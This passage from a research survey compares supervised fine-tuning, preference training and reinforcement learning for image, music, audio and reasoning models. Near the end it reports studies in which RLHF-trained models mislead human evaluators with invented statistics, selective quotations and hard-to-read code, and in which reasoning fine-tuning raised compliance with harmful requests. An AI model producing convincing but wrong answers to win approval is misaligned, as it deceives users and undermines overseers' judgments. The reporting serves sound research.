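where $R$ is the number of statements in the reference, $M$ is the number that the caption matches, and $E$ is the number of correct statements that only the caption makes. A caption that matches six of ten reference statements and adds three correct ones scores 0.69, compared with 0.60 if the extra details earned nothing. The score's correlation with human ratings was 0.55 with short COCO-style references and 0.66 with detailed human ones. References written by GPT-4o did almost as well, at 0.65.

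Style is harder to specify through a reward. Each reference gives the model an example of suitable length and tone, but Sun and colleagues had to set by hand how length affected the reward for different kinds of request. They penalised length four times as heavily in detailed descriptions as in answers to general questions, and slightly rewarded it in answers that required complex reasoning. The right balance between coverage and accuracy also depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research in which some visually impaired people wanted captions to cover more of the image, while others cared more about avoiding mistakes. A developer with a particular audience could train the model on references written for that audience, then use preferences or corrections to reduce the remaining mistakes.

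## Generating images and sound from text

Image and sound generators produce a picture or recording from text, the reverse of captioning. Thousands of pictures would suit the prompt "Phoenix rising from stone altar", but a dataset that pairs it with one of them records only one acceptable answer. "Ground truth" here therefore means either an example paired with the text or an output that people chose.

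Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), the standard reference-based score for image generators, measures how closely a whole set of generated images resembles a set of real ones, and ignores the prompts. In *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023), people judged images that nine models generated for 100 COCO captions. FID ranked the models in nearly the reverse of the human order, with a correlation of −0.90. One known cause is a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. Increasing it worsens FID, but people usually prefer the results.

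### A preference loss for diffusion models

Most current image generators are diffusion models. During training, a program adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to an image $x$, and the model predicts that noise from the noisy version $x_t$ and the prompt $c$. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many steps. The training loss is the squared error of the prediction:

$$e_\theta(x) = \|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2$$

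Here $t$ is the noise level, which the program picks at random. SFT uses the same loss on a smaller set of images.

DPO needs the probability of a complete output, which is impractical to calculate for a diffusion model because many sequences of steps can lead to the same image. Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace, Dang and colleagues introduced in 2023, works with single steps instead. The log-probability of one step falls as the squared error grows, so the error can take its place. Let $g(x) = e_{\text{ref}}(x) - e_\theta(x)$ be the amount by which the model has become better than the starting model at removing noise from image $x$. For a preferred image $x_w$ and a rejected one $x_l$, the loss is

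$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[g(x_w) - g(x_l)]\big)$$

The differences in error are tiny, so $\beta$ is large, typically in the thousands. With $\beta$ at 2,000, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.31 when the average error falls by 0.0003 on the preferred image and rises by 0.0002 on the rejected one.

The preference pairs come from Kirstain and colleagues' web app. A user types a prompt, sees two images and picks one or declares a tie. The app then replaces the rejected image with a new one, and the user chooses again. The larger release of the dataset has about 850,000 pairs, excluding ties. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike (a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5), and early variants of the newer and stronger SDXL.

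These choices are hard for others to predict. Friends and colleagues of the researchers matched the users' choices 68.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for random guessing under a scoring rule that gives partial credit for ties. PickScore, a model trained on the choices, reached 70.5%.

### SFT on the preferred images

The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) reports that Diffusion-DPO made SDXL's images more appealing and closer to their prompts. It also reports that the tuned model beat a larger version of SDXL with an extra refinement model. But training on good images alone might have produced those gains. The obvious control is SFT on the preferred image of each pair, the same control researchers used in translation.

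*SUDO* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The table gives, for each automatic score, the share of 500 prompts on which the fine-tuned model's image scored higher than the original model's. PickScore, HPS and ImageReward estimate human preference, Aesthetics estimates visual appeal, and CLIP measures how well the image matches the prompt.

| Score | SD 1.5, SFT | SD 1.5, Diffusion-DPO | SDXL, SFT | SDXL, Diffusion-DPO |
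|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 75.0% | 73.8% | 19.4% | 72.6% |
| HPS | 90.2% | 71.8% | 44.6% | 79.8% |
| ImageReward | 80.0% | 61.0% | 42.4% | 69.8% |
| Aesthetics | 77.2% | 60.0% | 31.8% | 47.2% |
| CLIP | 60.4% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 63.0% |

SFT helped the weaker model, and beat Diffusion-DPO on it, but harmed the stronger one, SDXL. Peng and colleagues repeated the test on two other sets of prompts. Across the three sets, SFT lowered 14 of SDXL's 15 average scores, while Diffusion-DPO raised 14 of the 15.

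The likely reason is that most images in the dataset are better than what Stable Diffusion 1.5 produces, so imitating the preferred ones improves it, while many of the preferred images come from models weaker than SDXL, so SFT pulls SDXL towards their lower quality. *InPO* (2025) gives the same explanation for the same pattern. Diffusion-DPO avoids the problem because it learns from the difference between two images, so it can learn what makes one better even when both are mediocre.

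These evaluations used no human judges, which is a weakness. PickScore was trained on choices from the same app as the training data, and HPS and ImageReward also learned from human preferences, so all three could share biases with the labels. *ToPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial check with GenEval, which tests whether an image has the objects, colours and positions specified in its prompt. The paper used released models, whose training budgets differ.

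| Model | Original | SFT on preferred images | Diffusion-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.438 | 0.488 | 0.459 |
| SDXL | 0.578 | 0.546 | 0.592 |

The order is the same as with the preference scores, so the damage to SDXL is probably not just a matter of taste.

### What the rejected image contributes

Peng and colleagues also tried a preference loss without any rejected images from the dataset. Their method, SUDO, pairs each preferred image with a random image from elsewhere in the training data, which almost never fits the prompt. It gives equal weight to this comparison and the ordinary SFT loss. These are the average scores for SDXL, with ImageReward multiplied by 100:

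| Further training | PickScore | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.10 | 35.86 | 50.6 |
| SFT | 21.48 | 35.67 | 30.9 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 22.57 | 37.30 | 81.1 |
| SUDO | 22.34 | 37.53 | 104.0 |

SFT and SUDO trained SDXL on the same preferred images, but SFT made it worse while SUDO improved it. Some of the benefit of preference training therefore comes from contrasting the target with another image, even one that no person rejected. Contrasting it with a random image mostly teaches the model to match the prompt. This may be why Diffusion-DPO, which uses images that people rejected, still has the higher PickScore.

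The choice of rejected example matters, though. When Peng and colleagues made the rejected image by blurring the preferred one or swapping parts of it, Stable Diffusion 1.5 did worse than with SFT alone. Artificially damaged translations were also poor training material.

A label for a whole image also doesn't indicate why that image won. For the prompt "a robot with black visor and number 42 on its chest", one image may win because the number is legible, while differences between the two backgrounds are irrelevant. ToPO keeps the Diffusion-DPO loss but gives more weight to the image regions and denoising steps where the starting model's errors on the two images differ most, especially in regions linked to words in the prompt.

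For Stable Diffusion 1.5, Xu and colleagues started from the model already fine-tuned on preferred images, so their results also show what preference training adds after SFT. With uniform weights, ImageReward rose from 0.64 to 0.77, but GenEval fell from 0.488 to 0.471. With ToPO's weights, both rose, to 0.81 and 0.509. They ran each configuration only once in this test. For SDXL, they skipped SFT and started from the original model. Sixteen people compared images from the ToPO-trained SDXL model with Diffusion-DPO's, and preferred ToPO's 63.3% of the time.

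### Two thousand selected images

If SFT harmed SDXL because the images were too poor, better images should make SFT work on a strong model. For example, Dai, Hou and colleagues (2023) pretrained Meta's Emu, a diffusion model, on 1.1 billion images and then ran SFT on just 2,000.

Automatic filters cut billions of images to 200,000. Trained annotators reduced these to 20,000, and specialists who understood photography chose the final 2,000 for qualities such as composition, lighting and colour. People also wrote new captions for these 2,000 images.

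Annotators found the fine-tuned model's images more appealing than the pretrained model's for 82.9% of one set of prompts and 91.2% of another. The images also matched their prompts better, perhaps because of the new captions. To test how many images were needed, Dai and colleagues compared several versions with SDXL for visual appeal:

| Images used for SFT | Preferred to SDXL | SDXL preferred |
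|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 73.9% |
| 100 | 60.3% | 38.2% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 35.0% |
| 2,000 | 67.0% | 30.4% |

The first hundred images produced most of the improvement. Dai and colleagues think the pretrained model could already generate attractive images and only needed guidance to do so consistently. This resembles LIMA's result with 1,000 demonstrations. They also stopped training while the loss was still falling, because continuing would have narrowed the range of images the model could generate.

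Emu's training set also reflects human preferences, because annotators chose its images, whereas Pick-a-Pic's users could only choose between two generated images. This makes Emu strong evidence that SFT on selected images can improve a capable model. It doesn't show that SFT is better than preference training, because Dai and colleagues had no preference-trained version of Emu to compare it with, and SDXL differs from Emu in its pretraining and design.

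### Music: raters and users

Musical taste varies even more than taste in pictures. *MusicRL* (Cideron, Girgin and colleagues, 2024) used reinforcement learning to fine-tune MusicLM, a Google model that generates music as a sequence of audio tokens, and compared two sources of reward.

One reward combined an automatic measure of how well the music matched the prompt with a model of sound quality. The quality model learned from raters who scored clips from 1 to 5 and were told to ignore musicality. The other reward came from 300,000 choices by members of the public, who typed a prompt into a web app, listened to two clips and gave a trophy to their favourite. These users had no instructions about what to listen for.

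Experienced listeners then compared the models on 101 prompts. The win rates exclude ties.

| Model | Compared with | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt match and quality reward | MusicLM | 83% |
| User preference reward | MusicLM | 74% |
| Both, with user preferences last | MusicLM | 87% |
| Both | Prompt match and quality reward only | 66% |
| Both | User preference reward only | 62% |

The models trained on a single source did about equally well, and using both worked best. But the test may have favoured the prompt and quality reward, since Cideron and colleagues asked the listeners to consider prompt match and sound quality as well as overall appeal. Users evidently cared about other things, because they preferred the clip with the better prompt match only 51.6% of the time and the clip with the higher quality score 53.3% of the time.

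The reward model trained on users' choices predicted new ones with 60% accuracy, which is also how often members of the research team agreed with users. Such a noisy reward is easy to over-optimise. Training on it started to go wrong in under 2,000 steps, while training on the other rewards could continue for around 10,000.

Fine-tuning used only text prompts, not real recordings. Cideron and colleagues did not test SFT on well-liked music, so a musical equivalent of Emu might have done as well.

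### Sound effects and a control without labels

Text-to-audio models often leave out a sound or put sounds in the wrong order. In *BATON*, Liao, Han and colleagues (2024) had annotators judge whether each of about 2,700 clips from TANGO, a diffusion model, matched its prompt. When the prompt described a sequence of three sounds, 59% of the clips did not match.

They trained a reward model on these labels and used its score $r$, between 0 and 1, to weight the ordinary denoising loss:

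$$L = r(c,x)\,\|\varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)\|^2$$

Training also included TANGO's original loss on real recordings to prevent overfitting. A clip scored near 1 counts fully, and one scored near 0 hardly counts. Most scores were close to 0 or 1, so the method is nearly the same as SFT on the high-scoring clips. Unlike DPO, it never pushes the model away from bad clips.

BATON includes a useful control trained on the same clips without their scores. The results are given as CLAP similarity between the generated audio and the prompt, for prompts with three sounds.

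| Further training | CLAP similarity |
|---|---|
| None | 35.9% |
| SFT on real recordings | 36.1% |
| SFT on real recordings and all generated clips | 37.5% |
| BATON, with the same clips weighted by score | 41.9% |

Most of the gain came from the human judgments, since training on all the clips helped only a little. The reward model also uses CLAP's embeddings, which may have inflated BATON's score here. But 40 listeners also rated BATON higher than TANGO for match to the prompt, with an average of 4.41 out of 5 compared with 3.83. They did not rate the unweighted control.

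Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2026) built the preference pairs for *TANGOFLUX* without human labels. Their model generates five clips for each of 20,000 prompts, and the clips that CLAP scores highest and lowest for each prompt form a pair. After training on these pairs with a version of the Diffusion-DPO loss, the updated model generates a new set of clips, and the cycle repeats. They also tried one round of preference training on BATON's labelled clips. Listeners' ratings are given here as Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players.

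| Preference training | CLAP similarity | Sound quality (Elo) | Match to prompt (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.431 | 1,325 | 1,253 |
| BATON's clips | 0.437 | 1,253 | 1,392 |
| Own clips, one round | 0.453 | 1,446 | 1,467 |
| Own clips, several rounds | 0.480 | 1,546 | 1,520 |

CLAP similarity follows human judgment only loosely, but listeners confirmed the improvement. Training on BATON's clips improved the match to the prompt but reduced sound quality. An older model, TANGO, generated those clips, so this may be a milder form of what happened to SDXL.

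Hung and colleagues also got better results by using new pairs of clips in each round. CLAP similarity kept rising until the fourth round, whereas it began to fall after the second when they reused the first set of pairs.

During training, the model's error rose on both the preferred and the rejected clips, but faster on the rejected ones, which the DPO loss allows. Adding the SFT loss on the preferred clips slowed the rise and gave higher CLAP similarity, much as adding an SFT term had made DPO work in translation. Hung and colleagues' main comparisons do not include SFT on the preferred clips alone, so they do not show how much of the gain depended on the rejected clips.

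## Reinforcement learning and supervised training on the same correct answers

A program can check the answers to some tasks, such as whether an equation equals 24. On these tasks, researchers can compare SFT with reinforcement learning without any human preferences. If both start from the same model and the same problems and reinforcement learning does better, preference labels can't be the reason. Switching from SFT to RLHF changes both the labels and the training method, so these experiments help separate their effects.

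### A card game and a street map

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known experiment, in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter Llama vision model on two tasks. One was a card game in which the model had to combine the values of four playing cards into an equation that equals 24, using each card once. The other was a navigation task in which it followed written directions through city streets, choosing a move at each point. Each task had a text version and an image version.

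The researchers tested the models under different rules from those used in training. Jacks, queens and kings counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. Navigation moves used compass directions in training and relative ones, such as "slightly left", in the test. The prompt always explained the current rule. In separate visual tests, the researchers trained models on black cards and tested them on red ones, or trained them on New York streets and tested them on 18 routes across nine cities.

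Each model began with some SFT. One copy of it then received more SFT on correct answers and another received PPO, with equal computation. In the card game, the model earned 5 points during PPO for a correct equation and lost up to 3 for a failed one. A program also flagged failures to the model, which could then try again, with a limit of five attempts.

| Task | Change at test time | Starting point | After more SFT | After PPO |
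|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | Face cards worth 11 to 13 | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | Face cards worth 11 to 13 | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | Relative directions | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | Relative directions | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Cards, images | Red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Navigation, images | New cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

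The contrast is much sharper than the one between SFT and RLHF on summaries and instructions. But most of the difference in the text navigation test comes from SFT getting worse. The model could already choose the right relative direction four times out of five, and more SFT on compass directions almost eliminated that ability. PPO gained only 3 to 11 points under changed rules. Its largest gain was in the new cities, where the percentages correspond to 14 completed routes out of 18, compared with three at the start and two after SFT.

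SFT mostly performed as well as PPO under the training conditions. The exception was the card game with images, where Chu and colleagues tried ten more SFT configurations and none exceeded 30%. They suggest that SFT fit the many words of reasoning at the expense of the few that identify the cards. The PPO reward may have helped because it deducted an extra 1.5 points for misreading a card.

PPO's advantage also depended on the repeated attempts. In the text card game, training with ten attempts raised accuracy under the new rule by 6.0 points, while training with one attempt raised it by only 0.5. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included mistakes and the program's feedback, but accuracy under the new rule still fell.

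### Why reinforcement learning needed SFT first

When Chu and colleagues skipped the initial SFT, every PPO run on the text card game failed. The original model wrote long, rambling responses, and the program could not extract an equation from them to reward.

GRPO can have the same cold-start problem, and its formula shows why. For a group of $G$ sampled answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, it adjusts answer $i$ according to

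$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each correct answer gets $A_i = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) describes this problem in programming languages with little training data. Without SFT, most of the model's programs had syntax errors and earned nearly identical low rewards. After SFT, the programs ran and some passed more tests than others, so GRPO had differences to learn from.

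Too much SFT can also limit what reinforcement learning achieves afterward. PPO could not restore Chu and colleagues' navigation model after SFT had reduced its accuracy with relative directions to below 1%. In *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems* (2026), GRPO worked best on models trained for 8 to 10 passes through the SFT data. It added almost nothing after 12 or 14 passes, although those models had scored higher before GRPO.

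The SFT stage may also limit the final result. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) studies the assignment of diagnosis-related group codes to hospital stays and reports that models that were stronger after SFT generally remained stronger after GRPO. GRPO made the first answer more accurate but lowered the chance that at least one of eight answers was right.

### Turning the references into a reward

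Chu and colleagues' reward accepted any valid equation, while each SFT example contained one particular answer. A closer comparison would give reinforcement learning the same references as SFT. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, do this for general instructions. Their model generates eight responses to each prompt, and the reward for a response $y$ is its similarity to the human-labelled reference $y^*$:

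$$r(y, y^*) = \frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\|E(y)\|\,\|E(y^*)\|}$$

Here $E$ is an existing text embedding model, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the response and the reference. A response can therefore earn a high reward by expressing the reference's meaning in different words, whereas SFT rewards only the exact wording.

The researchers trained three models on 100,000 examples from each of two instruction collections, Tülu and Infinity. This table shows on how many of 18 standard tests RLSR with Sentence-BERT embeddings scored higher than SFT.

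| Starting model | Tülu | Infinity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 12 | 16 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | 13 | 9 |

A larger embedding model raised the last row to 15 and 12. On AlpacaEval, which compares open-ended answers, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Infinity scored 21.0% after SFT, 26.3% after RLSR and 30.7% after both. Having a model learn from its own outputs can therefore produce a better model from the same references, but it requires more computation.

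The count of 18 tests overstates how much RLSR teaches, though. The smaller Qwen model scored 81.5% on grade-school maths before training on Tülu, 73.5% after SFT and 83.2% after RLSR. On one programming test, SFT raised the model's score from 56.7% to 65.2% and RLSR left it unchanged. Many of RLSR's wins thus come from damaging a capable pretrained model less than SFT does. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was also 10 to 30 times as high in the SFT runs as in the RLSR runs. The AlpacaEval result is better evidence that the model learned something from RLSR, because pretrained models do not follow instructions reliably.

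The embedding model is another complication because it adds knowledge of which sentences mean the same thing. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, tested a reward that doesn't use one. Their tasks require a model to combine familiar parts in new ways. For example, a model that has seen "jump twice" and "turn left" in other commands must translate "jump twice and turn left" into the actions JUMP JUMP LTURN. After an SFT stage, Fu and Liu trained the models using GRPO, with a reward of 1 if the output matched the reference exactly and 0 otherwise. GRPO beat SFT on all eight test sets for both a Llama and a Qwen model, by 0.3 to 6.6 points. When they sampled many answers per question, the two methods did about equally well, so GRPO had mainly made the models more likely to give the right answer first.

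SFT can also train a model on its own outputs. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the model generates several answers, a program discards the wrong ones, and SFT trains on the rest. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares this method with GRPO on the same prompts. On one prompt set, GRPO scored 77.8%, 10.9 points higher than rejection-sampling fine-tuning. Repeating the rejection-sampling method narrowed the lead to 7.7 points, so training on the model's own correct outputs still did not match GRPO. On out-of-distribution problems, GRPO's lead was only about 3 points, which was within the margin of error.

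Reinforcement learning does not always outperform SFT. *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026) compares the methods on writing correct calls to outside software. The GRPO reward came from the same scoring function as the final test, which should have favoured GRPO. Yet SFT was best in 15 of the 18 settings where the training and test data came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, GRPO was best in 29 of 54 settings and SFT in 19, but GRPO's average lead over SFT was less than one point. Tool calls leave little room for alternative wording, so imitating the reference may already be close to the best way to train a model to write them.

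### Varied instructions and worked reasoning

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue that Chu and colleagues' SFT failed because its training instructions never changed. If face cards are always worth 10 in training, a model can learn to answer correctly without using the sentence that explains their value.

They tested this on the text card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. After SFT with the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", the models scored zero when the prompt renamed the moves. The researchers then kept the new names in the prompt but scored the answers by the old ones. A Qwen model succeeded 93% of the time and a Llama model 90%. Both could still solve the puzzle but were ignoring the new names in the prompt.

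The remedy was to vary the instructions during SFT, using random words for the Sokoban moves and different values for the face cards. Lin and colleagues also tried replacing bare answers with worked reasoning. Their reinforcement learning baseline was GRPO after a brief SFT stage on the same kind of reasoning. These are the success rates for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Training | Cards, original rule | Cards, face cards worth 11 to 13 | Sokoban, original | Sokoban, moves renamed with random symbols | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes |
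|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 61% | 6% | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| SFT on answers, varied instructions | 78% | 7% | 91% | 84% | 9% |
| SFT on reasoning | 95% | 86% | 100% | 22% | 28% |
| SFT on reasoning, varied instructions | 96% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| GRPO | 93% | 80% | 90% | 55% | 10% |

Varied instructions solved the problem with renamed moves but hardly helped when face cards were worth 11 to 13. When face cards were worth 5, varied instructions alone raised accuracy from 23% to 71%. The 11-to-13 test also requires arithmetic with numbers that never appeared in training, so Chu and colleagues' card test measured that skill as well as whether the model would follow a new rule.

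With both changes, SFT beat GRPO on nearly every test. However, the GRPO baseline was sometimes weak. The Llama model trained with GRPO solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles even under the original conditions, compared with 99% for the best SFT. It did beat SFT on card games with five cards, 37% to 23%. Lin and colleagues also took the worked reasoning from another Qwen model, which they had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning, and kept only its correct solutions. SFT could pass on what reinforcement learning had found, but these results don't show that SFT could have done as well without reinforcement learning.

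### Longer training and stronger models

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied the more realistic case of a model trained on mathematics and tested on other subjects. They ran SFT on about 20,000 problems with long worked solutions from a larger Qwen model, keeping only those with correct answers. Scores in programming and science often fell at first, then recovered and rose above their starting level, so a researcher who stopped training early could conclude that SFT does not generalise.

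The table gives results for a pretrained Qwen model with 14 billion parameters.

| SFT data | Maths | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Human-written solutions of mixed quality | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |
| Short solutions from the larger model | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Long reasoning, 20,000 problems once | 92.9% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
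| Long reasoning, 2,500 problems eight times | 94.9% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| Long reasoning, 20,000 problems eight times | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| Long reasoning on an arithmetic game | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |

Training eight times on 2,500 problems worked better than training once on 20,000, although both runs used the same total number of examples and updates. The human-written solutions, which often skipped steps, made the model worse even at maths. The arithmetic game resembles Chu and colleagues' card game, yet training on long reasoning about it improved the model's programming and science. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned general habits such as checking its work and backtracking.

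These benefits required a capable model. With the same data and training, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test. It kept writing long responses, apparently imitating the form of the reasoning without its substance.

Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the 14-billion-parameter model with the same problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, but the SFT model was trained on a larger model's solutions, while the GRPO model was trained only on its own attempts. They also did not match total computation, and they caution that the result does not establish a general advantage for SFT. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also offers an explanation based on the training data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples of vision-language models to narrow the generalization gap with RL.

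### Learning new skills and keeping old ones

Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of SFT and reinforcement learning measure whether a model keeps its existing abilities rather than whether it gains new ones that transfer. Chu and colleagues' text navigation test does not separate the two, because the model lost an existing ability with SFT and improved it with PPO.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measured how much a model's older skills decline when it learns a new one. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, then tested it on unrelated tasks such as programming and common sense. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-off each method could reach between the new task and the older skills. With GRPO, the older skills stayed almost unchanged as the new one improved.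 SFT could reach similar scores on the new task, but only with substantial forgetting.

The amount of forgetting closely followed the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues studied this with a small network that classified handwritten digits as even or odd, where any digit of the correct parity counted as a correct output. Suppose the network initially assigns a picture of a 4 probabilities of 50% for "4", 10% for "8" and 40% for "9". Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "8" equally, so the network can mostly keep outputting "4". SFT with "0" as the label for every even digit forces a much larger change, though both networks end up correct.

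In this setting, the divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 71% in the language models. Shenfeld and colleagues then built SFT labels that required the smallest possible change, which here would keep "4" five times as likely as "8". SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off. Forgetting depended on how far the targets were from the model's existing behaviour.

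They also tested whether the benefit came from learning to avoid wrong answers. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO. A preference-style method that contrasted correct and incorrect answers from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT. The benefit therefore seemed to come from training on the model's own fresh outputs, not from using wrong answers. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that on-policy methods caused less forgetting than SFT.

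More careful tuning of SFT can remove much of this advantage. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) reran several of these comparisons with lower learning rates and fewer examples per update. On a tool-use task, one such SFT run scored 1.0 point below the run with the best new-task score but kept 9.3 points more on older skills. In their rerun of a test from *Retaining by Doing*, a well-tuned SFT run matched GRPO on the new task with essentially no loss on other tasks.

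Joshi and colleagues also compared SFT with self-distillation fine-tuning, an on-policy method that uses references. The model generates its own answer, and a copy of the model that is given the reference guides it at each token. This method was less sensitive to its settings than SFT, but it could also cause severe forgetting when researchers chose settings only for the new task. When they chose settings for both learning and retention, SFT was competitive. On-policy training thus makes forgetting easier to avoid, but it isn't required.

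The trade-off can also favour SFT when the new skill matters most. *Scalpel vs. Hammer*, by Rajani, Gema and colleagues, compared the two methods using the same model and maths problems. It found that reinforcement learning brought only minor gains in maths, while SFT brought larger gains but did more damage outside maths.

Average scores can hide the loss of a particular skill. Ren and colleagues found that SFT on long reasoning improved models' performance in programming and science but made them more likely to comply with harmful requests. The trained models often justified complying, for instance by deciding that a request was "for educational purposes". Such justifications appeared in 6% of the original model's responses to harmful requests, 31% after SFT on short solutions and 67% after SFT on long reasoning, even though the training problems were all mathematics.

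## When human raters reward convincing but wrong answers

RLHF normally depends on human judgment. On tasks with checkable answers, researchers can test that judgment by comparing what people approve of with what is correct. Errors can arise because people prefer a wrong answer or because a reward model mispredicts what people prefer.

### Higher approval without higher accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for the first kind of error in two tasks. In question answering, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, then argued for its choice. In programming, the model wrote Python solutions to hard algorithmic problems. A solution counted as correct only if it passed every unit test for the problem, about 34 on average. Each unit test runs the program on one input and checks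 the result.

The researchers trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one for each task, first with SFT and then with PPO. For question answering, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of similar answers, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare responses from two models.

The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they used unit tests instead. In a pilot, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two easiest unit tests and 0 otherwise. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, close to the 0.63 between evaluators. For the full set of tests, the correlation with human verdicts was only 0.49.

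Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table shows the results before and after PPO.

| Task and reward | Change in human approval | Mistaken judgments | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
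| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after PPO, so the increase reflects how convincing the outputs were. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance.

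Before PPO, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory. Afterwards they were more consistent, with invented statistics or selective quotations that evaluators found persuasive. The model's programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. One faulty program passed all the tests its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests. The SFT model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the official tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

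Wen and colleagues also ran the same training with true correctness as the reward. Correctness rose, and people accepted far fewer wrong outputs than after training on the stand-in rewards. Human approval rose only slightly or fell, partly because this reward didn't encourage the model to explain its answers well. Reinforcement learning did much less harm with a correct reward, which suggests that flaws in the stand-in rewards caused the problem.

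### Doubts about the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original paper's code and reported major bugs that made the training unrealistic and easy to exploit. They fixed the bugs in one of the three settings, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human feedback can create an incentive to mislead people, but they dispute this demonstration of it.

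Because of weaknesses in the original design, the size of the increases in the table is a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. A reward for passing two easy tests is much cruder than a reward model trained on many comparisons, and it encourages programs that handle only easy cases. Wen and colleagues also list the question and answer options, but not the passage, as inputs to the task-specific reward model. Without the passage, that model cannot distinguish a real quotation from an invented one.

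*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in a different experiment. After RLHF, the share of responses that received the top satisfaction rating rose sharply to more than 80%. Responses in a simulated marketplace also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Confident wording hides mistakes

A persuasive answer doesn't need invented evidence. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested the effect of tone alone. They had five models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowd workers marked factual errors, with instructions to look up claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then checked 300 of the outputs carefully themselves. These figures leave out refusals to answer:

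| Hidden instruction | Outputs with a factual error, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The two groups ranked the three tones by error rate in opposite orders. Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the authoritative text, where the researchers found the most. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, which left less room for errors. The researchers' rates are rough because they come from only about 50 to 60 outputs per tone, but their rate for authoritative text is eleven times the crowd workers' rate.

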